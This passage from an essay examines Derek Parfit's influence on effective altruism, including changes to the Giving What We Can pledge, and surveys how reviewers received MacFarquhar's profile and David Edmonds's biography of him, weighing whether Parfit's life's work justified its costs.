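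That July he took part in Good Done Right, a conference on effective altruism at All Souls. On 21 April 2015 he discussed personal identity, future generations and effective altruism at Harvard, according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2015). Later that year he spoke at the Oxford Union. Edmonds dates the talk to June, but a catalogue entry for his *Full address* (2015) gives 10 October. In 2016 the movement asked for his explicit endorsement, and he replied at once that he would be happy to be an adviser.

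Edmonds compares the Oxford Union talk with an editorial that Parfit published in *Isis* as a student. The editorial singled out the possible suffering of a billion people in a nuclear war and the actual suffering of the world's poor. Edmonds concludes that half a century later Parfit was making "the same case". The causes are similar, but Parfit's reason for worrying about nuclear war had changed. By 1984 he thought the worst thing about such a war would be the loss of everyone who might have lived afterwards.

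### Did he turn the movement towards the future?

Edmonds told Yeoh that longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a leading moral priority, really began with Parfit's talks with the organisers and the change to the pledge soon afterwards. Jeff Kaufman's *GWWC Pledge History* (2023) lets us check part of this account. It compares saved copies of the organisation's website and identifies two relevant changes.

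Between February and June 2014, Giving What We Can replaced the promise to fight poverty with one to "help people in developing countries, now and in the years to come". Between late November 2014 and early January 2015, it dropped the reference to developing countries, so that members could give to whatever would best "improve the lives of others".

Only the spring change fits Edmonds's story well. Michelle Hutchinson made the case for the winter change in *Should Giving What We Can change its Pledge?* (2014), which the organisation put out for comment that October. She argued that one pledge could unite the whole movement and that the existing wording excluded people who thought helping animals was most effective. She expected little difference for anyone focused on the future, because the pledge "already explicitly includes people who will live in the future". Some readers of Kaufman's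 post disagreed about the spring wording, and one took "in the years to come" to mean that members should keep reconsidering where to give. Hutchinson was writing for the organisation only months after the spring change, so her reading is the better guide to what it meant.

Kaufman could find no discussion from the time of the spring change. Parfit may well have been behind it, since he signed that year and the new wording gave him much of what he wanted, but the evidence is Edmonds's account and the timing. Parfit plainly lost his other arguments, because the name, the word "pledge", the word "give" and the 10% minimum all stayed.

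Even if Parfit did win that change, calling it "the beginning of longtermism" is too strong. Ord was already working at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival, when he launched Giving What We Can. Hutchinson mentions members who already thought that averting future catastrophes was the best way to help humanity. MacAskill later made the case for longtermism with Greaves and Thornley. Their paper, *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, starts from the enormous number of people who could exist and the claim that when something happens does not affect how much it matters. Parfit had defended similar ideas for decades. He probably did more to turn the movement towards the future by writing *Reasons and Persons* than by arguing over the pledge.

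Parfit also did not want the movement to forget about poverty. At the Oxford Union, in remarks quoted on the EA Forum, he called the suffering and early deaths of the world's poorest people the greatest moral problem that rich people were likely to face. At the Oxford conference, he said that what now matters most is how we respond to risks to humanity's survival. These statements don't make clear which cause he ranked higher, and he may not have had a settled ranking. He ended the conference talk with Nietzsche's image of an open sea, which he had also used as the epigraph to *Reasons and Persons*.

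Edmonds returned to the movement in *Death in a Shallow Pond* (2025), which New Books Network summarises as the story of Singer's thought experiment and the young philosophers it moved to found effective altruism. Neri's hostile review, *Death in a Shallow Pond by David Edmonds*, also puts Singer, Ord and MacAskill at the centre and describes Parfit as a philosopher who impressed Singer. This is consistent with the biography's description of Singer as the movement's father and Parfit as its grandfather. A book about the pond naturally focuses on the movement's concern with poverty, where Singer's influence is most direct.

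### The money he spent himself

Baggini thinks Parfit had odd priorities for someone who believed the rich were not entitled to their wealth. Besides the costly photographic prints, Baggini cites the £3,000 Parfit once paid for proofs to see how a book's pages would look, and a house Parfit overpaid for by £50,000 because he had fallen in love with it. Baggini says it would take a kind of genius to reconcile this with what Parfit thought mattered.

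Edmonds seems not to have answered the charge, but he supplies a partial defence. He told Yeoh that Parfit gave up photography in about 2000, long before he signed the pledge, so the prints didn't break any promise to Giving What We Can. The pledge would have left him free to spend most of his income anyway. Parfit's own standard was much stricter. In the conference talk he said that the price of an evening's entertainment might save a poor person from death or blindness, and he compared people who see nothing wrong in keeping their money to people who thought they were justified in owning slaves. By that standard the prints are very hard to defend. But he said "we" throughout and never claimed to be an exception.

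## How did reviewers receive the profile and the biography?

### Notices of the profile

Magazine articles seldom get reviews, and MacFarquhar's profile drew only short notices. Brian Leiter, a philosopher of law, posted one on his blog, Leiter Reports, on 30 August 2011. He called the profile interesting and quoted the passage in which Parfit, aged eight, stops believing in God for good. "Well, almost", Leiter added, because Parfit still believed in objective moral truth.

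Johnson, a former philosophy professor, went further when he introduced his *Boston Review* interview with MacFarquhar. He admired her for taking people's ideas seriously and showing them in "flesh-and-blood lives", and thought she revealed her subjects' characters by making clear why their work matters. But he was praising her profiles in general, with Parfit as one example, and interviewers rarely begin by criticising their guests. MacFarquhar was more modest, telling him that philosophers would get much more out of Parfit's books than she could, and that his eccentricities add nothing to an understanding of his philosophy.

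It is harder to show that the profile became a standard source on Parfit. Tricycle and some blogs quoted it in the year it appeared. But Johnny Lyons, reviewing the biography for the Dublin Review of Books in October 2023, named Dancy's memoir as the most detailed earlier account of Parfit's life.

### Does the biography explain the philosophy?

Edmonds's book came out in spring 2023 and got far more attention than the profile. Literary Hub, which collects reviews on its website Book Marks, has extracts from three newspaper reviews there and classes them all as raves. Heller McAlpin in the *Wall Street Journal* and Oliver Traldi in the *Washington Post* both thought Edmonds made difficult ideas clear to outsiders, and Sarah Richmond in the *Times Literary Supplement* thought he had "pulled it off" against the odds. Traldi's one reservation was that Edmonds could have said more about how Parfit's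 work belonged to its time.

Phillips, who teaches philosophy at the University of Houston, agreed with them in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* in December 2024. Edmonds had to write both for philosophers, who already knew many of the stories, and for readers who had never heard of Parfit, and Phillips thinks he did this admirably. Phillips doesn't expect philosophers to use the book as an introduction to Parfit's ideas, but he says other readers are "in good hands" when they first meet some of the famous cases there, such as the teletransporter, which destroys your body on Earth and builds an exact copy on Mars.

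Mulhall had reached the opposite verdict in the *London Review of Books* in June 2023. He thinks half a dozen chapters are too few to cover Parfit's ideas, when *On What Matters* alone runs to about 1,900 pages. Parfit's work is also unusually hard to summarize, because he tested each claim against every objection he could imagine, and much of what readers learn from him comes from watching claims fail. Mulhall finds Edmonds's summary of the theory of personal identity fair, but calls his account of the non-identity problem "compressed and confusing".

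Mulhall objects even more to the biography's lack of criticism. Parfit loved trolley problems, in which a runaway train will kill five people unless you divert it onto a track where it will kill one. The philosopher Allen Wood, in a commentary printed in *On What Matters*, pointed out that real railways have fences, rules and safety checks, because the law requires companies to respect the people who might get hurt. Mulhall takes Wood to mean that the stories are not only unrealistic but also, by fixing the options in advance, encourage readers to compare outcomes and forget about rights, or about who allowed the danger to arise. On this reading, the method favours consequentialism from the start, and Mulhall complains that Edmonds never gives his readers a chance to consider this.

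Mulhall has a point, but such cases don't always favour the consequentialist. Samuel Freeman, reviewing *On What Matters* for The New York Review of Books in April 2012, describes one in which a doctor could secretly kill a patient and use the organs to save five others. Parfit agreed that the doctor should not, even though more people would live. The explanation Freeman gives is partly that patients could no longer trust their doctors. That is itself a bad outcome, so Mulhall could reply that the explanation is still biased towards consequentialism, even if the verdict is not.

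Lyons thinks Edmonds's descriptions are too disjointed, like a large painting seen through a magnifying glass, though he doesn't think they are wrong. He calls the biography "philosophy lite in the bad sense" and finds Dancy's twenty pages more illuminating.

Reviewers' own descriptions of Parfit's ideas are some evidence of how well the book explains them. Law & Liberty's *An Atheist's Guide to Sainthood*, a review by someone who dislikes Parfit's philosophy, says the biography summarises it clearly for non-specialists. But the review also says Parfit concluded that there are no persons, when he denied only that they have souls or anything similar. Baggini, who also admires the book, misdescribes Parfit's attitude to the repugnant conclusion. These mistakes may not come from Edmonds. Commonweal's *Ethics Math* (2023), by the philosopher Frank B. Farrell, praises Edmonds's "lucid accounts"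 and opens with an accurate version of the non-identity problem, though Farrell may have known the problem already.

Mulhall and Lyons are probably right that the biography gives readers little help in judging Parfit's arguments. But Phillips recommends it as an introduction to Parfit's ideas, and most of the other reviewers agree.

### Can a life count against a philosophy?

MacFarquhar saw no philosophical significance in Parfit's eccentricities, but many of Edmonds's reviewers did. In *He Wept at the Mention of Bach* (*Literary Review*, mid-2023), O'Grady recalls Nietzsche's claim that every philosophy is an involuntary memoir of its author. She thinks Parfit proves the point, since he almost seemed to be the creation of his ideas.

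Baggini, in Prospect in June 2023, called Edmonds's book surely the best biography of a philosopher since Ray Monk's life of Wittgenstein. Baggini praises Edmonds for refusing to reduce the philosophy to the personality, but he partly does so himself, since he thinks Parfit's peculiar cast of mind shaped his views at least as much as his brilliance did. His best example is Parfit's view of punishment. Parfit was so sure that nobody deserves to suffer that he refused to read a paper on retribution, and according to Edmonds he never felt resentment or wanted revenge.

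Baggini also tells how Parfit watched a film of Hitler dancing a jig after the fall of France and remarked that at least something good had come out of the German victory. Baggini thinks this shows Parfit's basic error, treating happiness as valuable apart from the person who feels it. The remark is shocking but consistent, since someone can think that Hitler's pleasure was a very small good and the victory an enormous evil. Anyone who believes that nobody deserves to suffer will find it hard to say why the pleasure was bad in itself.

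Mulhall thinks that connections like these put Edmonds in a dilemma. If Parfit's character has no bearing on whether his ideas are true, it is unclear why anyone should explain the ideas by telling his life. If readers think it does, they will dismiss the ideas as the projections of an odd man, which Edmonds especially wants to avoid. Mulhall adds that most consequentialists, whatever their temperament, oppose retribution because they think answering suffering with more suffering makes things worse.

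The dilemma leaves out another reason to write a philosopher's life, which is that biography can explain why someone worked on a question, or kept at it for thirty years, even if it doesn't help answer the question. Lyons sees this more clearly. He thinks nobody needs to know about Parfit's life to understand his work, though they might need to know about Wittgenstein's, but he accepts that good biographies of philosophers can have other purposes. He complains that Parfit's life wasn't eventful enough to justify so much detail.

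Mulhall also thinks that Parfit took analytic philosophy's ideal of truth-seeking to its natural conclusion, and that his story suggests this kind of philosophy tends to damage the lives of those devoted to it. One extreme case can't support that generalization. Earlier in the review, Mulhall says that most contemporary philosophers lead drab lives of teaching and administration, but if their method tended to produce recluses, we should expect more of them to be recluses.

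In *Imperfect Parfit* (November 2024), the most direct attack, Kodsi and Maier argue that Parfit's psychology "pollute[s]" his theories. They think he struggled to imagine minds unlike his own, and that disagreement upset him so much that he needed to make it disappear. At Harvard in 2010 he fell to the ground and pleaded with a class to accept that morality is objective. In *On What Matters* he tried to reconcile the rival moral theories. He lacked ordinary resentment and thought desert was an illusion. When Iraq invaded Kuwait, he followed the news closely, hoping to learn to hate Saddam Hussein, but could not.

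Kodsi and Maier see the same pattern in Parfit's views about death. Parfit believed that other times are as real as other places, and this comforted him. When the novelist Joyce Carol Oates lost her husband, he wrote to her that the dead are no less real for not being real now, just as people in New Zealand are no less real for not being here. She compared this to telling an amputee that his leg still existed in New Zealand. Kodsi and Maier conclude that a philosopher who lives so narrowly, and who dismisses distinctions that matter to everyone else, is more likely to have missed something than to have seen further than others.

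They concede that psychological speculation alone can't refute Parfit's claims about death. The same is true of his other claims, since where a belief comes from doesn't settle whether it is true. But their argument can lower our trust in some of his premises, because Parfit often used his reactions to imaginary cases as evidence. If he thought nobody deserves to suffer, and thought so because he had never felt resentment, his reaction is weak evidence, much as a colour-blind person's report is weak evidence about whether two shirts match.

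This only works where the argument depends on a reaction peculiar to Parfit. Readers can judge for themselves whether someone about to have their brain divided should fear the operation as much as death, or whether Clare should wait two months to conceive. People with very different temperaments have also shared some of his conclusions. Mulhall notes that Parfit's view of personal identity goes back to John Locke. The economist Tyler Cowen, in *On What Matters, vol. I, review of Derek Parfit* (2011), strongly agreed with him that not even evil people deserve to suffer. The same suspicion also applies to people who feel resentment, since they may believe in desert only because they feel it.

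Parfit's attitude to death doesn't quite fit the diagnosis either. Kodsi and Maier say that fear of his own death often drove him to work frantically. If his theory had simply been a projection of his feelings, we would expect him to have feared death less. They could answer that he believed the theory because he was afraid and it consoled him, but then their diagnosis would fit whether he was afraid or calm, so it wouldn't explain much.

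Their case is strongest on disagreement, because there it doesn't depend on biography. Mark Schroeder reviewed the first two volumes of *On What Matters* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews in 2011, long before Edmonds's book. He noted that Parfit was uncomfortable with disagreement and that this discomfort drove much of the argument, and he showed where he thought the argument went wrong. Parfit's psychology helps explain such a mistake, but only after someone has found it in the text.

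### Did the gamble pay off?

Edmonds ends by saying that a life like Parfit's may be worthwhile if the work is of "seminal value", but will otherwise seem "wasted and impoverished". He invites readers to decide, but thinks Parfit's "gamble paid off".

That depends partly on how good *On What Matters* is, and reviewers had doubts about it from the start. Schroeder called it "epochal" and one of the most collaborative works of philosophy ever written, but he did not think it showed that the rival theories agree. Parfit replaces what Kantians believe with a principle he considers more defensible, then derives a form of consequentialism from it using assumptions about reasons and value that Kantians may well reject. The result could still be a good moral theory, but it doesn't show that Kantians and consequentialists never deeply disagreed.

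Freeman gives an example of what Kantians would miss. Kant said that we must never treat people merely as means. If you take someone's leg to save another person's life, but refuse to take the other leg to save your computer, then on Parfit's reading you have not treated the victim *merely* as a means, because you gave the victim's interests some weight. Kant is usually understood to have meant that people have rights that protect them from such sacrifices altogether.

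Cowen, who loved *Reasons and Persons*, called the central part of the new book a failure. Parfit was asking which rules would make things go best if everyone accepted them, and Cowen thought this needed game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what other people choose. He argued that a rule to maximise the difference you make will not stop much pollution, because each person's contribution is so small. A rule based on the average effect of everyone's actions gives the wrong answer when one person's choice is decisive. If such rules are revised to cover every case, they become little more than an instruction to do good. Cowen also wished the new book had the kind of vivid examples that made the earlier one succeed.

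In February 2012, Kitcher attacked Parfit's use of imaginary examples in *On What Matters*. He argued that scientists have standards for making observations, but nobody knows what counts as judging an imaginary railway accident well, or how far a person's theory has already shaped the judgement. He called the book a grand attempt to elaborate a "fundamentally misguided perspective".

Parfit also tried to show that morality is objective, and he argued that many of his opponents didn't understand the question. According to Schroeder, Parfit claimed that Bernard Williams lacked the concept of a reason, that Simon Blackburn had no normative concepts, and that Schroeder did not believe his own theory. Schroeder replied that such claims remove as much agreement as disagreement, since many of these people shared Parfit's views about what matters. The claims also make it hard to see how Parfit could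 be so sure that he and his hero Sidgwick had the same concepts.

Blackburn, who thinks that moral judgements express attitudes, had been attacking this part of the book since 2011. The *Financial Times* commissioned a review from him and at first declined to print it, according to the blog post *Simon Blackburn's Review of Parfit* (2011). He had not changed his mind when he reviewed the biography for the journal *Society* in *David Edmonds, Parfit* (Blackburn 2023). He cites Aristotle and Augustine as allies who thought that people can improve or master their passions, but not from a position outside all of them. Even so, he seems to have liked the biography. The publisher's publicity, reprinted by the bookseller Akademibokhandeln, quotes him calling it "exemplary", though publishers choose the kindest lines, so the quotation is weak evidence of his overall verdict.

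According to Mulhall, Edmonds reports the mixed reception. He attributes the sense of anticlimax to the drafts having circulated for so long that most of Parfit's colleagues had already made up their minds. This may explain why the book caused less excitement, but it doesn't answer the objections.

Phillips asks which book Parfit took the gamble for. He says nearly everyone would agree that if any work of philosophy could justify such sacrifices, *Reasons and Persons* could. The case for Parfit's choice is strong if he made it under the pressure of 1981–84, but weaker if he made it later, for the sake of *On What Matters*. His life seems to have narrowed gradually from the early 1970s, so both books benefited. But he had lived this way for perhaps a decade when *Reasons and Persons* appeared, and the next book took 27 more years.

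Mulhall thinks the gamble failed by Parfit's own criteria, because he didn't convince the colleagues he respected. Nigel Warburton, who chose the biography for Five Books as one of the best philosophy books of 2023, also says it is generally accepted that Parfit did not show morality to be objective. An argument can be sound without persuading anyone, but Parfit himself held that we should at least doubt our own view when people who are as likely to be right disagree with us.

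Edmonds's standard is easier to meet, because work can be seminal without being right. Phillips credits Parfit, along with Thomas Nagel and T. M. Scanlon, with reviving the view that there are moral truths which science can't describe. Kitcher thinks that view is mistaken but denies that Parfit wasted his life. He compares Parfit to the medieval astronomers who refined Ptolemy's Earth-centered system and so set a standard that later, better theories had to meet. Baggini says Parfit failed "more brilliantly" than almost anyone else could succeed.

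Reviewers also questioned whether Parfit's life was a good one to live. Mulhall points out that someone could admire the work as much as Edmonds does and still think the life impoverished. Kodsi and Maier quote Edmonds's reply that Parfit "thrived" at All Souls, but they think the college indulged him when he needed constraints. They also think that thirty years spent rewriting an unsuccessful book is a fate to wish only on one's worst enemy.

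Parfit's devotion to his work also hurt other people. Susan Hurley, who had helped him finish *Reasons and Persons*, asked him to dinner when she had cancer, and he refused because he was busy with his book. Baggini quotes a friend who wanted to tell Parfit that this mattered too. Lyons calls the refusal callous, but adds that Parfit later let Hurley choose some of his photographs as presents for friends who had helped her, and that she thanked him for his "incredible generosity". Lyons thinks it too early to say that the gamble succeeded, and finds the early signs for *On What Matters* unpromising.

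### Future people in the reviews

Reviewers say little about effective altruism. Mulhall, Phillips and Lyons never mention it, though Mulhall discusses the non-identity problem at length. Kodsi and Maier give it one sentence, and Baggini mentions the Giving What We Can pledge mainly to contrast it with Parfit's spending.

Felix Haas says the most about Parfit's influence, in his November 2024 review in World Literature Today. He writes that Freud did not discover the unconscious but made everyone take it seriously, and that Parfit did the same for the moral importance of future people. Haas also accepts Edmonds's account of how Parfit turned the effective altruism movement towards the future. Old versions of the Giving What We Can pledge support that account only in part.

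The reviewer for Law & Liberty accepts it too, but regards effective altruism as a fad and expects only specialists to remember Parfit. The reviewer emphasizes Parfit's remark to a friend that human extinction distressed him because nobody would be left to listen to Mozart, and takes it as a sign that he didn't care about people. But future people's happiness was one of Parfit's two reasons for wanting to prevent extinction.

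Most reviewers left out Parfit's work on future generations, so they judged the gamble on only part of what he did. Edmonds encouraged this with a subtitle that makes saving morality the point of Parfit's life. But Kodsi and Maier, who are as hard on Parfit as anyone, call him the father of population ethics and describe the field as thriving. Counting that work makes the years before 1984 look like a better bet, but it does less to justify the decades that followed, which he spent mostly on other questions.
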